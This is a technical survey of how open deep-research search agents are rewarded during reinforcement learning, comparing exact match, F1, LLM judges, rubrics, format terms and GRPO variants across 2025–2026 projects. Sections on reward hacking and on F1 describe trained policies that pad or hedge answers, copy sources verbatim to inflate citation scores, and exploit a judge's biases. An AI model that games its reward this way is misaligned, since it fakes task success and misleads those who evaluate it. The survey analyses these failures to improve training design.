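# Reward design in open deep-research agent training recipes, 2025–2026

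## How a research agent is trained by reward

A deep-research agent is a language model that searches and reads sources over many steps, then writes an answer or a cited report. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity sell closed versions. Since early 2025, companies and universities, mostly in China and the United States, have published recipes for building open ones. A recipe describes a project's training data, search environment, learning algorithm and reward. The reward is a number that a program assigns to each finished attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in high-scoring attempts. Recipes differ mostly in how the reward is computed.

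### One question, from search to answer

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes a complete rollout, meaning one attempt at a task from question to final answer with all its tool calls. The question asks in which city and state the singer behind Curious, a women's fragrance, was born. The model reasons that it has to identify the singer, then writes a search query between two markers. When the surrounding program detects the closing marker, it runs the query and pastes the results into the text. These identify the singer as Britney Spears. The model reasons again, searches for her birthplace and gets a passage that mentions McComb, Mississippi. It runs a third search to check where McComb is, then answers McComb, Mississippi. A comparison model trained by the same method but without a search engine guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered Houston.

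Search-R1 feeds passages straight to the model, whereas an agent on the live web usually has pages to open. *WebDancer* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives its agent a search tool that returns ten titles with snippets, and a visit tool that takes a link and a stated goal. A second model reads the page and returns the relevant evidence with a summary. The agent alternates between thinking and using these tools until it answers. Recipes also cap the number of actions, so some rollouts end without an answer.

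A trajectory is the recorded text of a rollout, which includes both the model's words and text retrieved from the web. Jin and colleagues exclude the retrieved text from the training update because the model did not write it. Nearly all later work does the same.

### Two kinds of task

The fragrance question has a stored answer, so it permits a verifiable reward, a score that a program computes by comparing the agent's final answer with the stored one. Other requests have no reference answer. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, a survey from Huawei, distinguish a concise answer to an objective question from a structured, cited report on an open one. Two competent people asked to survey a field would write different reports, and neither report could serve as the reference. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences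 for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) attributes the difficulty of evaluating reports to this lack of reference answers. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) adds that reinforcement learning on reports needs tasks that already come with reliable criteria, which somebody has to construct.

Most early recipes therefore trained on short answers, where the reward is easy to compute. The skill carries over poorly to writing reports. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) tested several open agents on four report benchmarks in *DR Tulu*. The 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 model averaged 14.9 points, against 65.6 for their own 8-billion-parameter model, which was trained on reports. In the other direction, reinforcement learning on reports alone raised their model's average on three short-answer tests by 3.3 points. The comparison is not clean, because the two models started from different base models and the DR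 Tulu model had been trained on short-answer examples at an earlier stage.

### Cold start

A general-purpose language model does not reliably produce well-formed tool calls or put twenty of them in a sensible order. Many recipes therefore begin with a cold start, supervised fine-tuning on example trajectories before any reinforcement learning. A stronger model usually supplies the examples. Shao and colleagues collected theirs by rejection sampling. They had GPT-5 attempt each prompt, then discarded trajectories with the wrong format and, for short-answer prompts, those with the wrong answer, which left about 16,000.

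About half the projects that Li and colleagues tabulate skip the cold start. The others report steadier early training and faster convergence. Skipping the cold start seems acceptable when the questions are easy enough for an untrained model to get some right, as with Search-R1. When Shao and colleagues tried both approaches, reinforcement learning straight from the base model greatly improved the model, but a run that began with only 5% of the cold-start data did better.

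A model trained only by imitation copies one particular way of breaking up a problem, and it never learns what to do when its own search returns useless results. These limits are the reason to let it practise.

### GRPO, with a group of four

Practice needs a standard of comparison: was this rollout good for this question? An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper substitute, group relative policy optimization or GRPO. The model being trained, called the policy, attempts the same question several times, and the group's mean reward serves as the baseline. Each rollout *i* with reward *R<sub>i</sub>* gets an advantage:

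$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO, that among other changes drops the division by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = R_i - \text{mean}(R)$$

If two of four rollouts are right and two are wrong, with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Subtracting the mean gives advantages of +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, and dividing by the standard deviation doubles them to +1, +1, −1 and −1. Whether to divide hardly matters for this one question, because a larger learning rate would make up for the smaller advantages.

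Dividing by the group's standard deviation shifts weight towards questions the model almost always fails or almost always solves. If only one rollout of four is right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful rollout gets +1.73 with the division and +0.75 without it. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the update on a question points from the wrong rollouts towards the right ones. Its length scales with the group's standard deviation under GRPO, and with the square of the standard deviation if the division is removed. A group with one success in four therefore counts for 87% as much as an evenly split group under GRPO, and 75% as much without the division. For one success in sixteen, these fall to 48% and 23%.

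*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* treats this as a bias to remove, but it may not be a fault. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) acknowledges the bias but says the division makes training more stable. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, GRPO improved on the hardest questions while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. However, the simulation reduced each question to a single adjustable probability and involved no language model.

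Both formulas give every rollout an advantage of zero when all the rewards in a group are the same. If the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 1 or 0, 0, 0, 0, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero, as in the version given in *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The model learns nothing from these four rollouts, even though generating them took compute. If all four failed, the group contains no better attempt for the model to move towards.

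Groups of rollouts are often unanimous, meaning that all of them succeed or all of them fail. If the model solves a question with probability *p*, a group of *G* rollouts is unanimous with probability *p<sup>G</sup>* + (1 − *p*)*<sup>G</sup>*. For a question it solves one time in ten, 66% of groups of four and 43% of groups of eight are unanimous. Bay and Yearick estimate from recorded success rates on about 215,000 mathematics problems that 44% of groups of eight are unanimous. *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026) reports the extreme case, in which an all-or-nothing reward produced no variation within groups of four, the largest that fit on one graphics processor, and so gave no useful signal. Some recipes discard questions with unanimous groups during training and draw others, a practice called dynamic sampling.

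Dividing by the standard deviation also affects rewards built from several parts. WebDancer gives 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for correct format. If all four rollouts answer wrongly but two are well formed, the rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0. The advantages are then +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as if two answers had been right, so the small format weight has no effect. WebDancer avoids this by dropping any question that no rollout answers correctly. A recipe without that filter would train the agent on format alone, at full strength, on its hardest questions.

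Recipes normally use GRPO in a way that gives every token the model wrote in a rollout the same advantage. In the fragrance example, the third search gets as much credit as the one that found the answer. Jin and colleagues regard that extra search as self-verification, and it may be, but a reward given at the end of the rollout does not distinguish a useful check from an unnecessary one. Li and colleagues describe attempts to score individual steps, for instance with a small reward whenever a search result contains the right answer, but most projects still score only the finished rollout.

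### What goes into the number

The obvious component of the reward is correctness, and the simplest way to score it is to compare the answer's text with a reference answer. Exact match gives 1 if the answer equals the reference and 0 otherwise. F1 measures word overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, so if the reference is "McComb, Mississippi", the answer "McComb" scores 0.67 on F1 but 0 on exact match.

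Neither string comparison reliably credits a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference. Jin and colleagues list a failure on a question about the title of Weezer's debut album. The reference was "The Blue Album" and the model answered "Weezer". The passage it had just read described the album as self-titled and "The Blue Album" as a common name for it. Both comparisons score this defensible answer at zero.

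The alternative is a judge, a language model that reads the question, the reference and the answer and decides whether the answer agrees with the reference. Wu and colleagues used one even though their answers are short, arguing that string rules could not score them reliably and that the final evaluation used a judge anyway. A judge costs money at every training step, and the policy can learn to produce answers that fit the judge's biases.

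Other components cover how the agent worked or how it presented the result:

- **A format term** scores well-formed output, and an ordinary program can check it. In WebDancer it is 1 only if the whole output follows the required layout and every tool call is valid. Search-R1 has none, because the model already kept to the template.
- **A search term** depends on the number of searches or other tool calls, which a program can count. *O-Researcher* (2026) penalizes both too few and too many.
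- **A citation term** scores whether the cited sources support the claims attached to them. This takes a judge with access to the source text.

For reports, the main component is usually a rubric: a list of weighted criteria, typically written for one question, against which a judge scores the text. Shao and colleagues have the judge give each criterion *k* a mark *J<sub>k</sub>* of 0, 0.5 or 1, and compute

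$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k J_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

where *w<sub>k</sub>* is the criterion's weight. Weights can be negative, for faults. Imagine a rubric with a weight of 3 for naming the main benchmarks, 1 for explaining their limits and −1 for pasting in source text. A report that does the first fully, the second by half, and also pastes, scores (3 + 0.5 − 1) / 4, or about 0.63. Rubrics turn one vague judgement into several narrow ones, though the score can only be as good as the list. They are not confined to reports either: *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) applies a citation-aware rubric to search agents. Some report recipes skip question-specific criteria altogether. The judge in *O-Researcher* marks every report on the same four qualities: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability.

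### Reward hacking, and what people confuse with it

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the task better. In an example from Shao and colleagues, a model whose reward includes citation precision can copy retrieved passages word for word. The source fully supports each copied sentence, but the report is worse.

Project write-ups often describe such behaviour alongside two problems with different causes. One is training instability, where the optimization itself breaks down and performance collapses. Jin and colleagues found that larger groups sped up learning but could raise the risk of collapse, under an exact-match reward that leaves little to exploit. The other is tool noise, where a search service times out or a page fails to load and a sensible rollout gets zero reward. This noise can be harmless. The model that Shao and colleagues trained kept improving through a long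 stretch in which one tool consistently returned errors.

Random mistakes by the judge add noise to the reward signal, which is the problem *Noise-corrected GRPO* addresses. If the mistakes are systematic, such as a bias toward long reports, the policy can learn to exploit them, which is reward hacking.

Hacking and collapse need different remedies. A new reward term, for example, will not fix an unreliable search service. As a rule of thumb, training reward climbs during hacking while some independent measure does not, whereas in a collapse the training reward falls. But a gap between training reward and an independent measure does not prove hacking. Shao and colleagues noticed that the runs with the highest training reward were not always the best on outside benchmarks. They suspected that the runs had become tuned to what the training judge scores highly, and also that the training tasks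 did not match the benchmarks. Someone has to read the rollouts to determine the cause.

### "Open", and the projects to come

Projects that call themselves open differ widely in what they release. Released weights let others run the finished model, but rerunning the training requires the code, the data and, if a model judges the output to set the reward, the judge's prompts. Some groups publish only a paper, so outsiders have only its description of the reward.

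The main projects, by date of first publication:

- Search-R1: University of Illinois, University of Massachusetts and Google Cloud, United States, March 2025
- WebDancer: Alibaba, China, May 2025
- Kimi-Researcher: Moonshot AI, China, June 2025
- SFR-DeepResearch: Salesforce, United States, September 2025
- Fathom-DeepResearch: Fractal, India, September 2025
- Tongyi DeepResearch: Alibaba, China, with the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) following in October 2025
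- DR Tulu: University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI, United States, November 2025

Later work on rubric and citation rewards includes *O-Researcher* and *Chaining the Evidence*, both from January 2026, and *DEEPRUBRIC*, from June.

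## Search-R1: matching short answers over a fixed Wikipedia corpus

Search-R1 rewards an exact match between the agent's final answer and the stored one, which is about the simplest reward a search agent can have. The number and quality of the searches do not affect it. Jin and colleagues trained the agent on two public question sets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Natural Questions contains real Google queries with short factual answers, while HotpotQA contains questions that need facts from more than one document. The agent searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and gets three passages per query.

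Search-R1 does not use a neural reward model, a second network that learns to predict how good an answer is. The paper follows DeepSeek's reasoning for its R1 model: large-scale reinforcement learning is sensitive to the form of the reward, and retraining a reward model takes more computation and adds complexity. These reasons apply mainly to a network built for the purpose, and less to asking an existing language model whether two short answers agree, as later projects did.

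Masking retrieved text, which keeps it out of the training update, raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average exact match over seven question sets from 0.343 to 0.431. Few of the reward changes described below had as large an effect.

Search-R1's score of 0.431 compared well at the time with 0.304 for a model that received passages once before answering, and 0.276 for one trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine. These scores are now dated. They come from small Qwen2.5 models from 2024, answering questions that often need only one or two searches. Search-R1 is still used as a testbed, however. *What Broke & Why* (November 2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, uses the published 3-billion-parameter agent as its baseline.

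### What word overlap pays for

Suppose the reference is "Ada Lovelace" and the agent answers "Ada Byron Lovelace". Exact match gives 0. For F1, two of the answer's three words are in the reference, so precision is 2/3, and both reference words are in the answer, so recall is 1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1}{\tfrac{2}{3} + 1} = 0.8$$

Any reader would accept the answer, so F1 is more accurate here. But F1 gives every word equal weight. Against the same reference, "Ada Yonath", a different person who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry, scores 0.5, while "Augusta Ada King", Lovelace's married name, scores 0.4.

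F1 also rewards hedging. If the agent thinks Ada Lovelace and Grace Hopper are equally likely, naming one earns 0.5 on average, while writing "Ada Lovelace Grace Hopper" earns 0.67 whichever is right. With three equally likely two-word names, listing all three earns 0.5, compared with an average of 0.33 for picking one. Exact match gives every such list zero.

Looser measures reward padding even more. Recall alone, the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, does not penalize extra words. In Alibaba's *MaskSearch* project, Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025) found that this reward often led to hacking. They tried a length penalty, but it started only once the answer was eight times as long as the reference. If the reference is "Ada Lovelace", that leaves room to list eight two-word names. Their final recipe uses a judge.

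*R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tried a reward that checks whether the reference answer appears anywhere in the model's answer, and got long answers full of irrelevant material. *ZeroSearch* (2025) reports the same behaviour under exact match and cites it as the reason for switching to F1. This is puzzling because a padded answer earns no reward under strict exact match. *ZeroSearch*'s explanation would fit the looser check used in *R1-Searcher*.

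In the same experiment, Song and colleagues found that F1 worked far better than exact match as a training reward. The F1-trained model averaged 60.6% on three tests and the exact-match model 39.7%, with an answer counted as correct if it contained the reference. However, the string comparison was not the only difference between the rewards, because exact match gave −1 for a wrong answer, while the lowest F1 reward was 0. Both runs also penalized malformed output, which turns out to matter.

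### Changing the prompt, the reward and the optimizer in turn

In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result. They kept Search-R1's data, retriever and search loop, and varied the prompt, the reward and the optimizer separately, using models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Their reproduction of the original recipe reached 0.403 with the larger model, below the published 0.431. They note that other groups also had trouble reproducing the published result.

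Xu and colleagues first changed the prompt, keeping the exact-match reward and PPO. Search-R1's prompt makes the model reason between thinking markers every time it receives new information. Their alternative drops this requirement and lets the model search or answer directly. Average exact match rose from 0.403 to 0.422 with the larger model and from 0.289 to 0.297 with the smaller.

With the original prompt, the model produced more and more thinking blocks until training collapsed. Shortly before the collapse, the number of blocks in a rollout had a correlation of 0.43 with its reward, compared with roughly zero in the stable run. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model learned to add blocks because they happened to accompany success, though the correlation cannot establish that. In one example, the collapsed model was asked when the first Curious George book came out. It retrieved a passage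 giving 1941, repeated "1941" in one thinking block after another, and never submitted an answer. The stored answer was 1939, so submitting 1941 would have earned no reward.

For the reward comparison, they kept the new prompt and PPO. The table gives average scores over the seven question sets, measured both ways.

| Training reward | 7B, exact match | 7B, F1 | 3B, exact match | 3B, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
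| F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 | 0.288 | 0.350 |
| Exact match | 0.422 | 0.496 | 0.297 | 0.352 |
| F1 with penalties | 0.429 | 0.525 | 0.321 | 0.400 |

Training on plain F1 gave worse results than training on exact match, even when models were evaluated on F1. Early in training, the F1 model wrote slightly longer answers than the exact-match model, averaging 2.85 tokens against 2.42, as expected from a reward that tolerates extra words. Then its score fell sharply. Accuracy among the rollouts that contained an answer stayed fairly steady, but fewer rollouts contained one, a pattern Xu and colleagues call answer avoidance.

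Their repair subtracts 0.1 from a rollout with no search and 0.1 from one with no answer:

$$R_{F1+} = R_{F1} - 0.1 \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{no search}] - 0.1 \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{no answer}]$$

A rollout with neither gets −0.2. The penalties stopped the collapse at both model sizes and made F1 training outperform exact-match training. The study does not test the two penalties separately or add them to the exact-match reward, so it cannot show how much of the improvement depends on F1.

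The last comparison was between optimizers, with the new prompt and exact match. REINFORCE, a much older algorithm that reinforces rollouts according to their reward and has no second network, averaged 0.437 with the larger model, compared with 0.433 for GRPO and 0.422 for PPO. The order was the same with the smaller model, at 0.328, 0.315 and 0.297. The larger model made 1.35 searches per question after training with REINFORCE and 1.97 after training with PPO, which left it searching about twice even when one search was enough. GRPO training often collapsed, so its score presumably comes from an earlier checkpoint.

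Jin and colleagues had also seen GRPO collapse, but in their main 7-billion-parameter comparison PPO scored 0.431 and GRPO only 0.350. The ranking evidently depends on the rest of the recipe. Xu and colleagues attribute GRPO's instability to noise in the group average, and REINFORCE's stability to its having no baseline. But their appendix describes sampling five responses per question to estimate a baseline for REINFORCE as well, which weakens that explanation.

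Combining the new prompt, REINFORCE and penalized F1 gave scores of 0.442 with the larger model and 0.331 with the smaller. Xu and colleagues report relative gains of 3.9% and 4.2% over their reproduction, but those figures are percentage points. The relative gains are about 10% and 15%.

Little of this improvement came from the reward. With the larger model, the prompt added 1.9 points, replacing PPO with REINFORCE added 1.5, and replacing exact match with penalized F1 added 0.5. With the smaller model, the same changes added 0.8, 3.1 and 0.3 points. Gains of half a point or less could easily be differences between runs. The stronger case for the penalties is that they prevented a collapse.

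### Why silence can pay

Xu and colleagues attribute answer avoidance to scoring a missing answer zero, the same as a wrong one. If the model answers a question with probability *p* and its answers earn an average F1 of *q*, its expected reward is *pq*, so withholding an answer never earns more than giving one. When the model cannot answer the question, *q* is zero and both earn zero.

Search-R1's training objective also penalizes the model for producing text that its starting version would have been unlikely to write. A rollout that stops without an answer may incur less of this penalty, which would break the tie slightly in favor of not answering on questions the model can't get right. The model may then also stop answering questions it could have answered.

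The pull back towards answering also weakens as answers become rare. In a toy version where one parameter sets *p* through a logistic curve, the gradient towards answering is

$$p(1-p)\,q$$

With *q* = 0.4, this is 0.1 when the model answers half the time, but only 0.008 when it answers one time in fifty, because hardly any rollouts contain an answer to reinforce. If a bad stretch of training suppresses answers, the model may therefore never recover.

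A 0.1 penalty for not answering changes the gradient to *p*(1 − *p*)(*q* + 0.1). On a question the model has no chance of getting right, the gradient now favors answering, where before it was zero. The extra 0.1 barely helps once *p* is tiny, so the penalty has to apply from the start of training. Its effect might also be larger under GRPO than its size suggests, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small reward differences within a group of failures, as with WebDancer's format term.

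Exact match also gives zero for not answering, and because it gives no partial credit, *q* is lower and the incentive to answer is weaker. The model that never answered the Curious George question was being trained with exact match. *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use* (2026) describes a reimplementation of Search-R1's exact-match recipe on knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts. By the end of training, none of the model's 3,531 test outputs had a valid format. The zero for not answering helps explain why a model gets stuck, but not why plain F1 collapsed in Xu and colleagues' comparison while exact match, with the same prompt and optimizer, did not.

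The choice of optimizer does not fully explain these failures either. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) attributes collapse in Search-R1-style training to a flaw in GRPO that can make correct responses less likely along with incorrect ones, and contrasts GRPO with the more stable PPO. But the F1 run that stopped answering used PPO.

A similar failure occurred in *CodeScout* (2026), which trains an agent to find the parts of a program relevant to a task. The agent often used up its turns without submitting anything, and rewards fell to nearly zero. *CodeScout* added a bonus for finishing in exactly the maximum number of turns.

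Several F1 recipes already penalized missing answers before Xu and colleagues diagnosed the problem. Song and colleagues subtract 2 for malformed output, which includes output without answer markers, and *DeepResearcher* (2025) gives such output −1. This penalty may be why Song and colleagues found F1 stable and superior. Some later work still scores invalid outputs and wrong answers the same. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), for example, multiplies F1 by a format check, so both get zero. *R²-Searcher* (2026) subtracts 0.1 for invalid format, so an invalid output scores lower than a wrong answer.

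### Paying for form

Recipes can also add a bonus for well-formed output. Once the baseline is subtracted, taking 0.1 from every rollout that gives no answer has the same effect as adding 0.1 to every rollout that does. Search-R1 had no format reward, but a follow-up by some of the same researchers, *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), found that one helped. The follow-up gave a wrong answer in the correct format 0.2 or 0.4, depending on model size. The 3-billion-parameter base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, improved from 0.303 to 0.389 under PPO. The 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model fell from 0.385 to 0.370. Too large a bonus made the model overfit to format.

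Another experiment rewarded searches that retrieved a passage containing the right answer, even if the model then answered wrongly. This lowered the average score in three of four comparisons and raised it by 0.003 in the other. Rewarding the final answer alone seems to have taught the model to write useful queries.

In *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), a recipe for medical search, the agent's format score climbed steadily when it was awarded whether or not the answer was correct, while correctness fluctuated without improving. Giving the format score only for correct answers fixed this, but wrong answers and missing answers then both earn zero again, the same tie that caused problems in the F1 runs. Xu and colleagues' penalties are less open to this kind of hacking because they stop affecting the update once every rollout contains a search and an answer.

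### A judge in place of the string rule

Penalizing an agent for not answering doesn't fix how poorly F1 scores the answers it does give. In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with a 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model that searched the live web and was trained through GRPO with F1 as the reward. They then made a series of changes, one at a time. The first replaced F1's string matching with a small commercial model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, which compared each answer with the reference and marked it right or wrong. This work, done at Pokee AI, first appeared in October 2025 as part of the PokeeResearch project.

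They argue that exact match rejects correct answers that use different words, while F1 can reward false ones. They compared F1 with a judge on 1,176 answers and list cases where F1 rewarded wrong answers or gave correct ones no credit. F1 gave "June 3, 1943" 0.67 when the correct date of birth was June 2. It gave zero to "Second" where the reference was "2", and to "Autocrat" where the question asked who makes decisions in an autocracy and the reference was "one person".

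The judge-trained agent clearly outperformed the F1-trained one during training. Wan and colleagues plot the two training curves but don't give a number for the gain. Their headline improvement, from 61.4% to 71.1% across ten benchmarks, also reflects a different optimizer, better training questions and a procedure that lets the finished agent recover from malformed tool calls. On the same tests, the released Search-R1 model averaged 50.9% and solved fewer than 1% of the questions in BrowseComp, a set of hard web-browsing problems.

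The test somewhat favours the training judge, because a larger model from the same family, Gemini-2.5-Flash, graded the final answers. An agent trained to satisfy one Gemini model may score well with another for reasons unrelated to correctness. Wan and colleagues also trained a version with OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano as the judge, and it worked about as well, which reduces this concern.

Wan and colleagues also compared the small Gemini judge with the larger one. The two agreed on 97.6% of the 1,176 answers. They checked the 28 disagreements by hand and found the small model wrong in 15 and the large one in 13. The small model was too lenient in only four of its errors. This is reassuring, but the check would miss any bad answer that both models accepted.

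Giving a wrong answer a higher reward than no answer, which is close to what Xu and colleagues' penalty does, had almost no effect in this setting. This may be because Wan and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned model, whereas the clearest gains in the earlier format experiments came from base models.

A judge that rarely errs on ordinary answers can err more often during training. The policy makes many thousands of attempts, and training reinforces any that the judge wrongly accepts, so behaviour that exploits a rare mistake can become common. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that superficial patterns can trigger false approvals even when the judge has a reference answer. Exact match avoids this weakness because the policy earns the reward only by producing the reference string.

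There is less reason to use F1, because its errors are also systematic and the policy can exploit them easily. A nearly right date earns two-thirds of the reward, and listing several candidates can earn more than choosing one. For short answers with a known reference, a cheap judge looks like the better training signal, provided someone watches for exploitation. Exact match can serve as an independent check even when it isn't part of the reward, though a gap between the judge's scores and exact match would also open if the agent simply paraphrased more.

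## Alibaba's WebDancer to Tongyi DeepResearch: format terms and bare correctness

Alibaba's Tongyi Lab published four search agents in 2025, all trained on questions with short answers: WebDancer in May, WebSailor in July, and WebSailor-V2 and Tongyi DeepResearch in September. The author lists overlap heavily, so the papers show one group revising its own reward. The reward began as a judge's verdict plus a small format term, and Tongyi DeepResearch kept only the verdict. The 2026 version of the WebSailor-V2 paper describes a penalty for malformed output, which does much of what the format term did.

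### The same formula twice

WebDancer adds two yes-or-no scores:

$$R = 0.1\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.9\,R_{\text{answer}}$$

A rollout can therefore earn 1.0, 0.9, 0.1 or 0. A correct answer with a format error anywhere in the rollout earns 0.9. One invalid tool call forfeits the format score even if the agent recovers. Wu and colleagues kept the format weight small because the cold start had already largely taught the agent the format.

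They call the answers "inherently non-verifiable", an odd description of short answers with stored references. They meant that string-matching rules are unreliable, a weakness already seen in Search-R1. For example, one stored answer in WebSailor's training data is "Estimated Tree-Ring Chronology: 300-450 A.D.", which even a correct response is unlikely to match exactly.

Their other reason was that the final tests would also use a judge. Training and testing used the same one, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, so an agent that had merely learned what this judge accepts would also have done well on the tests. Wan and colleagues later addressed this worry in their recipe by training with a second judge from another company.

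Li, Zhang and Yin (2025) kept the formula in *WebSailor* but gave a different reason for it. They call the reward rule-based and say they adopted it "to avoid reward hacking". Only the format term, a tenth of the reward, is rule-based. A program can check that markers enclose each segment and that thoughts and tool calls come in the required order, but a language model decides the other nine-tenths. They do not name a hack that the combination prevents.

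WebSailor's questions also limit how accurately any judge can grade answers. Li and colleagues made the questions deliberately vague, for example by replacing an exact date with "in the early 2010s", and they acknowledge that some have more than one valid answer. The stored answer is always valid, but a rollout that finds a different valid answer counts as a failure.

### What a tenth of the reward does

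In a WebDancer group of four with one rollout of each kind, the rewards are 1.0 (correct, well-formed), 0.9 (correct, malformed), 0.1 (wrong, well-formed) and 0 (wrong, malformed). The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.45, so the advantages are about +1.10, +0.88, −0.88 and −1.10. Correctness determines the sign of the advantage, while format changes only its size. The malformed failure gets a negative advantage 1.25 times as large as the well-formed one.

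The format term matters more on hard questions. WebDancer samples sixteen rollouts per question. If one is correct and well formed, fourteen are wrong but well formed, and one is wrong and malformed, the mean reward is 0.15 and the standard deviation is about 0.22. The correct rollout then gets an advantage of about +3.85, each well-formed failure gets −0.23, and the malformed failure gets −0.68. The malformed failure's negative advantage is three times as large as that of each well-formed failure because the well-formed failures score so close to the mean.

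When every answer in a group is wrong, the training signal comes only from format, as the earlier WebDancer example showed. If fifteen wrong rollouts were well-formed and one was malformed, the malformed rollout would get an advantage of −3.87 and each of the others +0.26. WebDancer's sampling excludes such groups.

WebSailor's filtering rule is less clear. Its training objective, like WebDancer's, keeps a question only if some rollouts are right and some are wrong. The accompanying text instead describes removing groups whose rewards have a standard deviation of zero, and treats the two rules as equivalent, but they differ when the reward includes a format term. For example, four wrong answers that earn 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0 have a standard deviation of 0.05. The first rule would drop this group, but the program would keep it if it checks the standard deviation of the total reward. It might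 also copy the group, since WebSailor fills gaps in a batch by duplicating groups that pass the filter.

### Tongyi DeepResearch drops the term

The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* describes a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The team left out a format reward because the cold start had already made the model familiar with the required output format. Wu and colleagues had used the same argument to keep the format reward's weight small. The report does not specify whether a judge or a string rule decides correctness during training.

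Tongyi DeepResearch and WebSailor-V2 also stop dividing by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. With this reward, in a group of two right and two wrong answers, each right answer gets an advantage of +0.5 and each wrong one gets −0.5. Both papers also compare each rollout with the mean of the others in its group, not of the whole group. In a group of four, this only multiplies every advantage by 4/3.

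The Tongyi team could have kept a 0.1 format term at little risk, because they had already stopped dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation. For a group of wrong answers with rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, the advantages are ±1 with the division and ±0.05 without it.

It is less clear that the cold start makes a format term unnecessary, because the rate of invalid outputs in WebDancer depended heavily on the training examples. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on short reasoning examples, between 0.65% and 4.2% of outputs were invalid, compared with between 13% and 21% for long reasoning examples. Many of the invalid outputs in the long-reasoning group repeated themselves until they exceeded the model's context limit, the maximum amount of text it can handle at once. WebDancer's strongest agent, built on the reasoning model QwQ-32B, used the long examples.

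Tongyi DeepResearch's model had probably learned its format more thoroughly, because the team continued the base model's pre-training on a large amount of synthetic agent behavior before the cold start, including sequences of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. Rewarding only correctness also encourages proper formatting indirectly, because an agent that never produces a readable answer cannot earn a reward of 1. But this only works on questions that some rollouts get right. If every rollout fails, all the rewards are zero and do not reinforce the format.

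### How failed rollouts damage the model

*WebSailor-V2*, a September 2025 preprint, reports that using an unfiltered set of negative trajectories made training much less stable, and that long runs could end in "format collapse". The Tongyi team saw the same instability in preliminary experiments and calls the end state policy collapse. Neither team publishes the collapsed runs, so readers can't tell how quickly they failed or what the outputs looked like.

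Punishing failures can destroy the format because a negative advantage only makes a particular text less likely, and the lost probability can move to any other text, including malformed text. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so the update on a failed rollout also makes its correct format markers and sensible searches less likely.

Long rollouts make this worse because all four systems average the loss over tokens, so a long rollout counts for more than a short one. Suppose the model writes 8,000 tokens in each of two successful rollouts and reaches the 32,000-token limit in each of two failures. The advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, which balance across rollouts. Weighted by tokens, however, the successes contribute 8,000 and the failures −32,000. If an agent fails mostly by reaching the limit, most of its training signal would therefore make its own text less likely. This calculation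 does not appear in the papers, but it would explain why both teams single out such rollouts.

WebDancer and WebSailor did not report a collapse, but that does not show that their format term prevented one. WebSailor's reinforcement learning lasted only 50 steps because rollouts were slow, and both later teams report that the collapse happens after extended training.

### Excluding some failures and penalizing others

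Both teams exclude certain failed rollouts from the loss, such as those that exceed the length limit without giving a final answer. Such a rollout would get the same zero reward whether it was one search away from the answer or making no progress.

In the conference version of the second paper, *WebSailor-V2*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still exclude rollouts that run out of length, but they now assign a negative reward to those with explicit format errors or invalid tool calls. They explain that running out of length is an ambiguous signal, whereas a format error is something the model should learn to avoid. They credit the combination with preventing format collapse, though they show no run without it.

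| System | Correct answer | Format | Divides by standard deviation | Out of length, no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebDancer | 0.9 | adds 0.1 | yes | no special rule given |
| WebSailor | 0.9 | adds 0.1 | yes | no special rule given |
| WebSailor-V2 (2026 text) | value not given | negative reward for errors | no | excluded from the loss |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1 | none | no | excluded from the loss |

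The WebSailor-V2 preprint mentions the exclusion but not the negative reward. Both versions of the paper report identical scores on all five short-answer benchmarks, which suggests that they describe the same trained model. If so, the original training probably included the negative reward and the preprint omitted it, so a group that followed the preprint would have implemented a different reward.

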